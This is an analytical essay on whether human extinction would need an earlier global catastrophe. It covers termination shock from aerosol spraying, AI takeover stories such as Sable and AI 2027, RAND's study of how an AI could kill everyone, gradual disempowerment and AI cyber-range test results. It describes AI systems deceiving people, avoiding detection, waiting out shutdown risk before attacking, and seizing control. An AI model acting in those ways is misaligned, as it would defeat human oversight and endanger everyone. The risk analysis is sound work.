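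Economic output, however, is a poor guide to what people could do after a nuclear war. A country might keep a tenth of its economy and still lack working airfields, and large-scale spraying would take hundreds of aircraft. Parker and Irvine accept that a global nuclear war or a catastrophic pandemic could end the programme even if people wanted to continue it. They also point out that such a disaster would disrupt farming and healthcare, so aerosol injection would be only one of the technologies whose loss made the aftermath worse. Their argument rules out many of the smaller triggers, but it is weaker against Baum and colleagues' scenario, which assumed a collapse larger than any in modern history.

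Tang and Kemp (2024), in *A Fate Worse Than Warming?*, doubt that governments would resume spraying even if they could. They cite the COVID-19 pandemic, when an extra three billion vaccine doses would have been worth $17.4 trillion and would have cost between $18 billion and $120 billion, yet production stayed far too low. After a nuclear war, governments might ground their remaining aircraft for security reasons and put food first. Tang and Kemp call this kind of danger a latent risk because it is dormant in normal conditions and becomes active after a disaster.

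Another proposed trigger, unrelated to war or disease, is a solar storm. One at least as strong as the 1859 storm, the usual benchmark for extreme cases, could cut off electricity and damage satellites and aircraft electronics for months or even years. The cited estimates of the probability of a large storm over the next decade or so range from 0.46% to 20.3%, too wide a range to be much help. Such a storm would be a natural event, but dangerous mainly because of the technology it destroyed.

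Ending the programme safely could take decades. If people allowed only 0.2 °C of extra warming per decade, removing one degree of cooling would take fifty years. Tang and Kemp cite a model that puts the chance of an inadvertent nuclear war between the United States and Russia at 0.9% a year, which comes to about 36% over fifty years. Such a war might not stop the spraying, and the hidden warming would shrink over the decades, but a long phase-out still leaves plenty of time for a disaster to interrupt it.

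Whether the spraying would raise the total risk of extinction also depends on what it prevents. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a global collapse has a 10% chance of happening this century with or without spraying. Suppose also that it leads to extinction in 1% of cases without spraying and 3% with it. The spraying then adds 0.2 percentage points to the risk. But if climate change alone had more than a 0.2% chance of killing everyone, and spraying removed that danger, spraying would still be the safer choice.

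Baum and colleagues make a similar comparison for the permanent destruction of advanced civilisation, which includes extinction. They think it quite plausible that climate change alone is unlikely to cause it, which would count against spraying. But they acknowledge that a world with a stable climate might be stronger when the collapse came.

### The parts that AI could play

Neither of these scenarios needs AI. In others, an AI system could cause the first catastrophe, be the later threat, or both. It could also do harm by failing after society has come to depend on it, or it could help survivors recover.

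In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute tell a story in which one AI system causes a catastrophe and later human extinction. The system, Sable, escapes its developer's control and secretly gains money, computers and human helpers. It still needs people, so it releases an engineered disease that gives many of its victims cancer. Society turns to AI for treatments and labour, which gives Sable more computing power and influence over industry. Sable eventually becomes far more capable than humanity, and everyone dies.

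The disease is a precipitating catastrophe because it leaves humanity alive but weaker. However, Sable both weakens humanity and kills the survivors, so the question is whether it could have succeeded without the disease. It seems unable to at the time it releases the disease. But people might have voluntarily handed over the same computers and factories because doing so was profitable, in which case the disease only saved time. Yudkowsky and Soares's broader argument, that a superhuman AI would defeat humanity one way or another, doesn't depend on the stages in their story.

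*AI 2027*, a scenario from April 2025, has a "slowdown" ending and a "race" ending. In the race ending, the United States puts beating China ahead of safety, and everyone dies. For about three months, an AI system named Consensus-1 covers prairies and icecaps with factories and solar panels, working around the people who live there. In mid-2030 it decides people are too much of an obstacle. It kills most of them within hours with biological weapons, then uses drones to hunt down the survivors, including those in bunkers and submarines.

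Both attacks are parts of one plan by one actor, and the survivors have no time to recover in between. An AI that ran factories across the planet could probably also have killed a healthy population, though more slowly. The ending is therefore closer to extinction in a single blow than to a pandemic followed by a later threat, and it is a clear case of agency risk. It does require people to have lost control of industry and weapons beforehand, but this disempowerment can happen without a global catastrophe.

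In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the Ethereum cryptocurrency network, disputes the scenario's ending. He thinks the biological attack is far from certain to work, and that the scenario should account for both sides having extraordinary AI. Defenders with such AI might detect an outbreak early or stop it from spreading, and the drones would then face a large population that knew about the attack. If Buterin is right, extinction is less likely, but an AI facing capable defenders would have more reason to weaken them first. An earlier catastrophe might therefore account for a larger share of the remaining risk.

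In a fictional scenario for Marine Corps University Press, Zweibelson imagines AI systems that ruin civilisation without attacking people. An American system takes control of the country's defences on 27 May 2030, and a Chinese system responds within twelve hours. The two destroy each other, and nearly all advanced technology stops working. Humanity returns to seventeenth-century conditions. The world had roughly half a billion people then, so most of today's eight billion would presumably die. The story describes a first catastrophe but no later one that kills the survivors, and the AI systems that might have caused one are gone.

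A narrower AI failure could contribute to the aerosol scenario. Tang and Kemp expect a spraying programme to rely heavily on software, and Parker and Irvine think a cyberattack might conceivably disable the whole programme at once. An intact society would have months to repair the damage, so the AI failure would cause termination shock only if it affected much more than the spraying or if some other disaster prevented the repairs.

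AI could also weaken society gradually. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, contrasts two hypotheses about how AI might cause an existential catastrophe. On the conventional, decisive hypothesis, a superintelligent system causes it through a sudden, overwhelming event. On her accumulative hypothesis, smaller harms that people usually see as ethical or social problems build up until they pass a critical threshold. For example, false information might make people distrust public health advice while automated cyberattacks make hospitals less reliable. A disease that society could once have contained might then be much deadlier.

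The accumulative hypothesis resembles staged extinction, but none of the smaller harms has to be a global catastrophe. These harms could make a later threat fatal without an earlier catastrophe, as could the growing interdependence that Cotton-Barratt and colleagues mention. The hypothesis also covers existential catastrophes other than extinction. Crossing the threshold might leave people alive but lead to permanent stagnation or loss of control, as in accounts of gradual disempowerment.

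AI might also make a later threat less dangerous. Some language models can run on a single computer without the internet, so survivors with a solar panel could ask one how to purify water or treat an infection. This might address Rodriguez's worry that beginners would find survival harder than she expects. The model couldn't provide seeds or medicines, though, and the computer would eventually break. Any help that sped up recovery would leave less time for a later threat to arrive. But the same model might help a hostile group rebuild a weapon.

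### Would a collapse hold AI back?

AI is hard to treat as a separate later threat because it depends on the industry that a collapse would destroy. Training an advanced system takes large numbers of specialised chips, and data centres need a large, steady supply of electricity. TSMC in Taiwan makes most of the advanced chips, and ASML in the Netherlands is the only supplier of the machines that print their finest patterns. A war that destroyed either company's factories could set chip production back by years.

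A hostile AI would face a similar problem if it caused the first catastrophe. If it killed the people who run power stations before it had robots to replace them, it would soon lose its power supply. It would therefore have reason to wait or to limit the deaths, as Sable does while it still depends on people.

These limits might not be enough. Existing chips would keep working for some time after production stopped, and running a trained system takes far less computing than training one. A pandemic like the one in Rodriguez's Case 1 could kill half of humanity without damaging any data centres. The loss of human industry might hardly affect an AI with its own factories and power supply, like Consensus-1.

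The table illustrates the trade-off with invented numbers. The example uses an AI that an intact world could have stopped, because otherwise the first catastrophe would be unnecessary.

| Depth of collapse | Chance that a dangerous AI still works | Chance that it kills the survivors if it does | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 80% | 0.5% | 0.4% |
| Moderate | 30% | 5% | 1.5% |
| Deep | 1% | 30% | 0.3% |

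With these numbers, a moderate collapse is the most dangerous. But if a dangerous AI had a 10% chance of surviving a deep collapse, the figure in the last row would be 3%, and the deep collapse would be more dangerous than the moderate one. The danger depends on whether a collapse damages AI faster than it damages humanity's ability to resist AI. This depends heavily on the cause of the collapse, because a solar storm would damage data centres much more than a pandemic would.

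The condition that an intact world could have stopped the AI is also quite restrictive, because the AI must be strong enough to kill everyone in a damaged world but too weak to do so in an intact one. If AI systems improved quickly, they might pass through that range within a few years, and the first catastrophe would have to happen at about that time. After that, an AI could kill everyone without an earlier catastrophe. If AI improved slowly or defences kept pace with it, AI systems could stay in that range much longer.

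A collapse might also only postpone the danger. People who rebuilt industry would know that advanced AI was possible and might have old chips and papers to study. But an extinction after full recovery would not count as staged.

### What a scenario can show

Baum and colleagues describe a scenario as a claim about what could plausibly happen, not what is likely. Writing one can reveal interactions that specialists miss when they study each danger separately. Parker and Irvine note that nearly all earlier research on termination shock, the rapid warming that would follow if aerosol spraying to cool the planet stopped, examined its effects and ignored what might cause it. Baum and colleagues concluded that the most plausible cause was a societal collapse, because everyone would otherwise have a strong incentive to keep spraying, so the warming would strike people who were already in trouble.

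Writing out a scenario step by step can also expose gaps in it. The Stanford Existential Risk Initiative's *Extinction Scenarios for 2075* offers five short narratives as prompts for discussion. In one, synthetic compounds leak from a laboratory in 2047 and damage plant life and drinking water, and a second leak in 2067 makes things worse. The narrative gives no reason to think that humanity would have survived the second leak if the first had not happened. In the one narrative where AI is the main cause, certain social groups finance the systems and help them become unstoppable, but the story skips the steps between that and everyone's death. Both gaps might be fixable, but as written, neither story is an example of an extinction that needed an earlier catastrophe.

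Even a story with no gaps may be very improbable. The probability that two events both happen is

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B | A)

which can't be greater than P(A). If a story has five steps and each has an 80% chance of happening once the earlier ones have, the whole story has about a 33% chance. With ten such steps, it has about an 11% chance. These would be generous odds for most of the steps in the scenarios above.

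Extra detail often makes a story more convincing. In 1982, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman tested this on professional forecasters, as they reported in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983). They asked one group for the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations the following year. They asked another group for the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that relations would be suspended. Both events together can't be more likely than the suspension alone, but the average estimate was 0.47% for both and 0.14% for the suspension. The invasion supplied a reason for the break in relations, and the forecasters seem to have judged how well the story hung together instead of how many things had to happen.

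Readers can make the same mistake with a scenario of staged extinction. "A pandemic kills most people and the survivors later die out" leaves them wondering how. If the writer adds an aerosol programme, grounded aircraft and farmers with the wrong seed, each detail resolves one of the readers' doubts but also makes the exact story less likely.

Detail still makes a scenario easier to criticise. Buterin could dispute the biological attack in *AI 2027* because the scenario included one. *AI 2027* says it aims to be as concrete as possible because predictions about AI are often frustratingly vague, and it acknowledges that this means depicting only one of many possible futures.

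Even if a single story is improbable, its ending may not be, since many different stories can end the same way. If there were a thousand routes to extinction, each with a 1 in 100,000 chance, and no two could happen together, the total chance would be 1%. Baum and colleagues accordingly present their scenario as one of a family, with different collapses and different ways of running the spraying programme. Yudkowsky and Soares make a similar point about AI by comparing it to chess, where someone playing a far stronger opponent can expect to lose without being able to predict the moves. But that comparison assumes that the AI is far stronger than humanity and opposed to it, and the story of Sable is not evidence for either assumption.

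Counting written scenarios wouldn't show whether extinction would typically need an earlier catastrophe, because a writer who sets out to describe extinction has already chosen the ending and may add a second catastrophe simply because the first left too many people alive. Scientific American's *Will Humans Ever Go Extinct?* argues that because humans are hardy, a combination of catastrophes is the most likely way for the species to end. But hardiness also makes each combination less likely to be fatal, so it doesn't by itself show that a combination is the most likely cause.

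Tonn and Stiefel (2013), in *Evaluating methods for estimating existential risks*, consider using extinction scenarios as anchors, or reference points, when asking people for probabilities. A scenario could remind people of a route to extinction that they would otherwise overlook, but it could also inflate their estimates, as the invasion of Poland scenario apparently did. Researchers could test for this by giving different groups different stories, asking another group the same question without a story, and comparing the answers.

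## Whether AI could end humanity without an earlier catastrophe

In *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), three researchers at RAND, which is best known for its work on nuclear strategy, assumed that an AI system was trying to kill everyone with some of the most dangerous methods available, and examined whether anyone would survive. This is a harder test than writing an extinction scenario, because the writer of a scenario decides in advance that everyone will die.

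### RAND's search for a way to kill everyone

Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist, proposed the project and worked on it with Lathrop, an engineer, and Moon, a mathematician. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, he writes that they started with the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because humans are too adaptable, numerous and dispersed. They then tried to disprove it. They asked only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would try, and they didn't count a global catastrophe or the collapse of society as extinction.

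RAND researchers found no plausible way for AI to cause extinction with nuclear weapons. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) lists the three routes to nuclear war that they considered. A government could give an AI a part in launch decisions, the AI could deceive the people who make them, or it could gain unauthorised control of the weapons. Even if an AI launched all of the world's roughly 12,000 warheads, Vermeer, one of the researchers, expects some people to survive, because the fires would produce less ash than the impact that killed the dinosaurs and there are too few warheads to irradiate all usable farmland. This fits the famine models, in which about a billion people still had food after the largest war.

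Pathogens worried the team more. A disease that killed 99.99% of eight billion people would leave about 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. He also thinks engineered diseases could probably come close to 100% lethality. But if such a disease infected 99% of humanity and killed 99.99% of those infected, about 81 million people would survive, nearly all because they never caught it. Communities would isolate themselves once they understood the danger, so the AI would have to find and kill them some other way. Vermeer and his colleagues couldn't determine whether this was a likely route to extinction, but they couldn't rule it out.

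The third method was malicious geoengineering, or heating the planet on purpose. Vermeer doesn't think an AI could kill everyone by speeding up ordinary climate change, since people could move as far as the poles. But some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and last for hundreds or thousands of years. Enough of them could make the whole Earth uninhabitable. The team called this a true extinction threat that could disprove their hypothesis, though they were unsure what AI would contribute.

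Of the three methods, geoengineering is the hardest to reconcile with the strict version of the claim, that no single catastrophe could kill an undamaged humanity. It needs no earlier disaster, and an earlier collapse would hinder it, because survivors without a chemical industry couldn't make the gases. The main protection is that an intact world would probably notice the attempt. Somebody would have to hide production on a huge scale, and then hide its effects on the climate until it was too late to respond.

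Vermeer and his colleagues concluded that an AI would need four things to cause extinction by any of these methods:

- the objective of causing human extinction
- control over key physical systems, such as weapons or chemical plants
- the ability to persuade or deceive people into helping it and to avoid detection
- the ability to keep operating without human maintainers

They think the attempt would fail without all four capabilities. Vermeer writes that none of the scenarios could happen by accident and that each would be "immensely challenging to carry out". But he also describes extinction by AI as "not completely out of the realm of possibility", and thinks someone could plausibly create an AI with all four, perhaps unintentionally.

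This is less reassuring than the headline finding on nuclear weapons might suggest. The word "conclusively" makes the hypothesis hard to refute, since a scenario can be worrying without being conclusive. Examining three methods also doesn't rule out others.

An actor could also combine methods so that none had to be nearly perfect. Suppose two methods each miss one person in 10,000. About 80 people would survive both if the methods missed people independently, and 800,000 would survive if both missed exactly the same people. The truth would probably lie between these figures, but people on a remote island might well escape both a disease and a bomb, so multiplying the two survival rates overstates how deadly the combination would be.

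The team also came close to endorsing staged extinction. In a passage that The Sociable quotes, they warn that even a population large enough to recover could face a high risk of extinction, because it would be much more vulnerable to the next catastrophe. They mention natural catastrophes in particular. These are so rare that "high" seems too strong unless very few people survived. The warning is more convincing if the AI that caused the first catastrophe still works and could cause another.

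### Taking control first

A month after RAND published its study, the non-profit Existential Risk Observatory (2025) argued in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* that testing weapons one at a time was the wrong approach. The Observatory saw no reason why a future AI would limit itself to the three methods RAND researchers had thought of. Its main objection, though, was that an AI wouldn't need to kill everyone to take control.

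Its example is the German bombing of Rotterdam in 1940, which killed about 1,150 people. The Netherlands surrendered, although the bombing had killed only about 0.01% of its nine million inhabitants. An AI might likewise show enough force to make resistance look pointless. It might also manipulate what people believe, or pay them to do what it needed. Once it was in control, it could cause extinction "by any means and over any timespan". A reply in the comments adds that an AI would not need to hurry, because it might have billions of years to carry out its plans. If this is right, isolated communities that escaped the pandemic in RAND's scenario would still face agency risk.

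However, the Dutch had already fought a much stronger army for four days when Rotterdam was bombed, and the Germans threatened to bomb other cities too. The Dutch surrendered because they could see the threat was real. An AI would need a comparable means of coercion, and getting one is a large part of what RAND found would be so difficult.

Another commenter on the Observatory's article objected that losing control of AI wouldn't make it easier to wipe out humanity with nuclear weapons, and that even a rogue AI would have limited tools. On this view, the Observatory had changed the question from extinction to takeover without describing a method for either. The reply was that a ruler can order some people to kill others, as past genocides show.

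The occupation of the Netherlands illustrates both points. Controlling the country allowed the Nazis and their collaborators to murder about three-quarters of its Jewish population, which they could not have done from across the border. But even with a population registry, a police force and a railway network, they didn't find everyone in hiding before Germany's defeat ended the occupation, a deadline that an AI with no enemies left would not face.

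A patient AI could still fail, because people in hiding could multiply. A hidden group of 1,000 that grew by 1% a year would number about 145,000 after five centuries. The AI would have to find people faster than they multiplied, which would take sensors, machines and energy almost everywhere. It might instead reduce births. If every generation were half the size of the last, eight billion people would die out in 33 generations, or roughly 800 to 1,000 years.

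The AI would have to stay in control for all 825 years. If it had a 1% chance each year of losing control, through a technical failure, a rival AI or a successful revolt, its chance of lasting that long would be only about 1 in 4,000. If the yearly risk were 0.01%, it would have about a 92% chance. The argument that an AI would face no deadline therefore depends on its control being nearly permanent, which is a stronger assumption than that it takes control at all.

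An AI in control would also need a reason to kill everyone. The Observatory says that extinction could follow "if desired", but an AI has less reason to desire it once people are no longer a threat. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt expects a takeover by misaligned AI systems, whose goals conflict with what people want, to kill a large fraction of humanity, but he thinks literal extinction is unlikely. He describes the notes as low-effort and the topic as very speculative.

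Levin, in *John Clark Levin's Shortform*, finds the middle of that range less plausible and expects either relatively few deaths or outright extinction. He argues that people would fight back, so they would be unlikely to die passively as a side effect of rapid industrial growth unless they lost all power almost at once. But fighting back could also lead to an outcome in between, since a long war with an only somewhat stronger AI could kill billions and still leave survivors.

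### Does a takeover count as the first catastrophe?

RAND and the Observatory disagree partly about what AI could do. Their dispute also raises a problem of definition, because an AI takeover resembles the first stage of a staged extinction, in which people are still alive but have lost much of their ability to deal with what comes next.

An AI takeover that killed 0.01% of humanity would not fit the definition of a precipitating catastrophe. It would cause about 800,000 deaths, too few to meet either of the usual death thresholds for a global catastrophe, though the economic damage might still qualify. If the same AI also carried out the killing that followed, that killing would not come from a causally distinct threat.

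Widening the definition of catastrophe to include any takeover would preserve the claim, but reduce it to little more than the point that an actor must gain the power to kill everyone before doing so, which is obvious without evidence from heath hens or nuclear winters. The wider claim also loses an implication that made the original interesting, that humanity would probably get a visible disaster and some chance to recover before the end. A takeover might be hard to notice, and if the AI's control were permanent, there would be no recovery period.

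People who agree on every probability can still disagree about the typical version of the claim, that most extinction risk follows an earlier catastrophe, if they differ on whether an AI takeover counts as a catastrophe. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the total risk of extinction this century is 1%. Of this, 0.3 percentage points come from ordinary staged extinctions, 0.1 from single blows that don't involve AI, and 0.6 from an AI that takes control with few deaths and later kills everyone. Then 90% of the risk follows an earlier catastrophe if takeovers count as catastrophes, and 30% does if they don't.

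It seems better to keep the narrower definition and accept that AI may be an exception, though these cases show that not every AI takeover is one.

| Sequence of events | Is there an earlier global catastrophe? | Is the extinction staged? |
|---|---|---|
| An AI takes control with few deaths and later kills everyone | No | No |
| An AI causes a pandemic because it can't take control otherwise, then kills the survivors | Yes | Borderline, because one actor causes both stages but needs the first |
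| After a nuclear war, governments give an AI powers they would otherwise have withheld, and it kills everyone | Yes | Yes, if it couldn't have succeeded without the war |
| An AI takes control with few deaths, and an asteroid that people could once have deflected kills everyone | No | No, although losing control made humanity more vulnerable |

The third case deserves more attention than RAND and the Observatory give it in their argument. Governments made desperate by war might give an AI control of food distribution, policing or weapons because nothing else seemed able to manage them. The war would then have helped cause the extinction, and preventing the war would help prevent the takeover.

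The first case calls for different precautions. Vermeer recommends reducing the number of nuclear weapons, restricting potent greenhouse gases, improving pandemic surveillance and researching AI safety. Most of these measures would make a particular weapon less available or less effective, but would do much less against an AI that already controlled factories and governments. Stored food and refuges would give people some time, but this would help only if they could take back control. On the Observatory's view, then, most of the effort should go into preventing the takeover.

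Vermeer also argues against stopping AI development as a precaution, because people care about its benefits and the danger is highly uncertain. The Observatory criticises this argument too. RAND's study doesn't settle the matter, since how hard it is to kill everyone is weak evidence of how hard it is to take control.

### Losing control without a disaster

People might also lose control without any AI trying to take it. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue that economies, governments and cultures have served human interests fairly well largely because they could not function without people. If AI did most of the work, that protection would weaken.

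The economy is their simplest case. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of American output, and about 60% of output goes to pay for labour. Firms produce what people want because people have money, and most people have money because firms need their work. If a firm gained an advantage by replacing its staff with cheaper AI, its competitors would have to do the same. The people who lost their jobs would have less to spend, and so less influence on what firms produced.

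Something similar could happen to governments, which have needed their citizens as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues compare a state funded by AI profits to countries that live on oil revenue and depend less on their citizens' consent. Even a dictator has to keep enough soldiers loyal, because soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd, but automated security forces would remove that limit.

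Culture is a less obvious case. An ideology that badly harmed its followers used to lose influence when their communities failed. If AI systems could spread ideas among themselves, such an ideology might persist without healthy human followers.

Kulveit and colleagues don't expect these systems to keep each other in check. For example, if the government taxed AI companies and gave everyone an income, people could still buy food, but they would rely on a government that no longer needed them. Companies could also use their growing wealth to influence the politicians who were supposed to regulate them.

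None of this requires a sudden jump in AI capabilities, a secret plan or a global catastrophe. But as Sienicki and Sienicki point out, delegating decisions to AI isn't enough to disempower people permanently. People may keep the right to reverse those decisions, and they may have other ways of getting the work done. The loss of influence becomes permanent only when they have no realistic way to restore it.

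Disempowerment might not kill everyone. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In the relative case, people might be richer than they are today but control a shrinking share of the economy. This would be a great loss, but there is no obvious reason anyone would die of it. In the absolute case, people would struggle to meet basic needs because AI-run businesses could outbid them for land, energy and raw materials, or because maintaining the supply chains that people rely on was unprofitable.

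*Gradual Disempowerment* covers how people could lose influence in much more detail than how the last of them would die. It says that extinction could plausibly follow, since people need substantial resources to flourish. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) uses the same idea in its model of gradual loss of control, which ends with people unable to afford what they need to survive.

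But some people who couldn't buy food could still grow it. Rodriguez estimated that one to two billion people are subsistence farmers, and many of them buy very little. They might survive without the wider economy, provided they kept their land and the climate stayed suitable. For everyone to die, the AI-run economy would have to take or ruin the land everywhere, including places where farming is poor and few businesses would want to build.

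AI could conceivably end humanity without an earlier catastrophe if the economy kept growing regardless of its effects on people. Kulveit and colleagues quote the AI researcher Andrew Critch, who thinks that automated industries could come to sustain a whole economy without humans, and that pollution, resource depletion or armed conflict could then kill everyone. If this happens, he expects the last deaths to come between 2040 and 2050. The pollution he describes is a habitat risk on a planetary scale, and it could kill people without any AI hating or hunting them.

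A slower decline is also possible. One contributor to Imagining the Digital Future's *Algorithms used to align AIs with their human principals don't work 100%* suggests that people might lose control without noticing and gradually dwindle over a generation. Low birth rates alone couldn't cause extinction that quickly. Even if births stopped, many of today's children would still be alive in seventy years, and if the population halved each generation, extinction would take centuries. Extinction within a generation would require many early deaths, which people would probably notice.

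In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) argues that the gradual accounts by Kulveit and colleagues and by Kasirzadeh describe feedback that makes the danger worse but neglect feedback that could slow it down. One of the main things he thinks they leave out is the reaction of people who lose their work and political influence, who may organise, vote for restrictions or refuse to use the technology. He borrows an image from the historian Alex Roland, in which a technology opens a door but people decide whether to go through it.

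Kulveit and colleagues discuss resistance and propose limits on AI autonomy, taxes on AI revenue and stronger democratic institutions. They doubt that such limits would hold for long, because a country or company that ignored them would gain an advantage. This argument seems a fair reply to the idea that ordinary regulation would be enough, but it doesn't show that societies would gradually become powerless without a serious fight.

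A serious fight could also be the first stage of extinction. Jedlička expects the approach of very advanced AI to cause major social conflict, perhaps before the technology arrives. If that conflict stopped the transfer of power to AI, humanity might be safer. If it grew into a world war, the survivors could be unable to control an AI that they could have controlled in peacetime. Gradual disempowerment is therefore a clear exception to the claim that extinction would come in stages only if no such war happens along the way.

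### Would an AI wait until it no longer needed people?

The fourth capability on RAND's list, operating without human maintainers, may be the hardest to get. Vermeer and his colleagues note that if a pandemic killed enough people, the infrastructure on which AI now depends "would almost certainly shut down". The AI would then fail before it could reach the isolated survivors.

*Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of arguments about AI risk, records a speaker who expects superintelligent AI to arrive before AI that can maintain itself, so even a very powerful system would depend on people for a time. If civilisation collapsed during that period, the AI would die out and some humans would survive.

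This argument is quite strong for that period. It means that an AI attack could be a terrible global catastrophe without causing extinction, as the staged claim would lead us to expect. But the period may not last, and a capable AI might hold back until it was over, as Sable does. Meanwhile, the AI would have reason to appear useful and to encourage people to build robots, power stations and chip factories that could run without humans.

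How long an AI would wait before trying to kill everyone depends on the risks of waiting. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it has a 1% chance of succeeding if it acts now and a 50% chance if it waits until machines can maintain it. Each year, there is a 20% chance that people discover its plans, shut it down or replace it with a newer system. If the AI cares only about succeeding, it does better to wait as long as 0.8^n × 50% is greater than 1%, where n is the number of years until machines can maintain it. This is true for up to 17 years. If the yearly chance of being stopped is 50% instead of 20%, it is true for only up to five years.

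In this model, better oversight therefore makes a successful attack less likely overall. However, it could also push an AI to attack early, when it has little chance of killing everyone but might still kill a lot of people. If the attack destroyed the AI along with much of the world's industry, a separate later threat could still kill the survivors, which would be a staged extinction in the full sense, with AI as the cause of the first catastrophe.

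The model assumes an AI that plans years ahead and is willing, or wants, to cause extinction. A system with a short-term goal might do great damage without considering what would happen to its power supply. A person who wanted everyone dead might also order an AI to attack at once, and the AI might obey even if the attack would destroy it. In either case, the AI's dependence on people would give it no reason to hold back, but would still make killing everyone harder.

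AI's dependence on people could also end without any AI planning for it. Firms already have reasons to automate mines, power stations and factories, and in the gradual scenario they would keep doing so simply to cut costs. As this happened, people would lose their influence over the economy and the protection that comes from AI needing them to keep the power running. This is because an economy that could run without human workers could supply the capability on RAND's list that would be hardest for a hostile AI to acquire in secret.

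## What tests and incidents show about AI as a cause of catastrophe

No economy can run without human workers yet, and most of the evidence about AI from 2025 and 2026 concerns smaller achievements, such as breaking into a computer network or deceiving an opponent in a war game. These achievements are relevant to whether AI could help cause a first catastrophe, but they are much weaker evidence that an AI could kill the survivors.

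### What each stage would require

An AI could help cause a global catastrophe without controlling the world, having a hostile aim, or continuing to work afterward. A person could use it to make a weapon, a government could follow its advice in a crisis, or it could wreck shared infrastructure while pursuing an unrelated goal.

Killing the survivors would take much more. An AI that hunted them would need the capabilities on RAND's list, including operating without human maintainers. An AI that made the planet uninhabitable wouldn't have to find anyone, but it would still need a lot of working industry.

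| | Helping to start a catastrophe | Killing the survivors |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Almost any goal, or a person's order | A lasting aim to kill people, or activity that ruins every habitat |
| Reach | Enough of the world to do severe damage | Everywhere that people could live |
| Time | Hours to months | Possibly years or generations |
| Power and repairs | People can provide them | Machines must provide them |
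| Most relevant evidence | Cyber tests, incidents, biology trials and war games | Robotics and industrial automation |

### Attacks on computer networks

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) builds simulated company networks, called cyber ranges, and measures how far AI models get in attacking them. One range, The Last Ones, has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported in April 2026 that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it. The model failed on Cooling Tower, a range that focuses on the computers that control industrial equipment. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of the model had finished both ranges by May.

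Those networks were small and had no active defenders, and the models started with access to them. AISI has since built harder ranges. The hardest so far is Zero Energy, described in AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December. It has stronger security, and its designers didn't deliberately leave a way in. According to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026), it took five months to design, build and secure, and AI solved it the first time AISI used it.

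| Range | Reported | Model | Completions |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | May 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | May 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | May 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | December 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | December 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
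| Zero Energy | December 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

The run counts for the two Astra models come from Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* and exclude one GPT-6 Astra run that an unrelated technical fault cut short. The median GPT-6.2 Astra run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

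The conditions still favoured the attacker. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, and a setup error gave them more access to internal systems than intended. The network had automated protection, but neither people nor AI responded to the attack. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) cautions in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* that the result doesn't prove AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, or that it could evade a capable security team.

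A separate test in September supports his caution. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model consistently found and exploited serious weaknesses but didn't succeed against fully hardened targets. Its average success rate in simulated network attacks was 100%, up from 94% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It scored 52% on evading detection, compared with 51% for the older model. An AI secretly preparing to take over the world would have to avoid detection for a long time, so the lack of progress on evasion is somewhat reassuring.

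A model's failure on a test may not be reassuring for long, because it is weak evidence of what later models will be able to do. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of cyber task that the best models could complete had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. At that rate, it would grow about sixfold in a year. Later models exceeded the trend, although AISI had only six tasks of eight hours or more to measure them with. The Cooling Tower test went from unsolved to solved in about a month.

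Actual attacks have done far less damage than these results might suggest. In November 2026, an attack forced Britain's Department for Work and Pensions to take some services offline, but regular benefit and pension payments continued. According to IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears*, Prime Minister Andy Burnham said the attack appeared to involve AI, but investigators hadn't finished. The NCSC found that recent AI-assisted attacks relied on weaknesses that weren't new, and that AI tools made attacks faster, more persistent and cheaper without giving attackers wholly new abilities.

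Such attacks are becoming more common, though. The NCSC received more reports of them in November than in the previous six months combined, according to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*. Hacks on software that supermarkets use across Europe also caused some British meat suppliers' fridges to heat up overnight, according to the Korea Times' *UK's biggest-spending government department confirms it was hit by cyberattack* (2026). The article doesn't attribute those hacks to AI, but they are a small example of how a software failure can spoil food.

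### The Hugging Face incident

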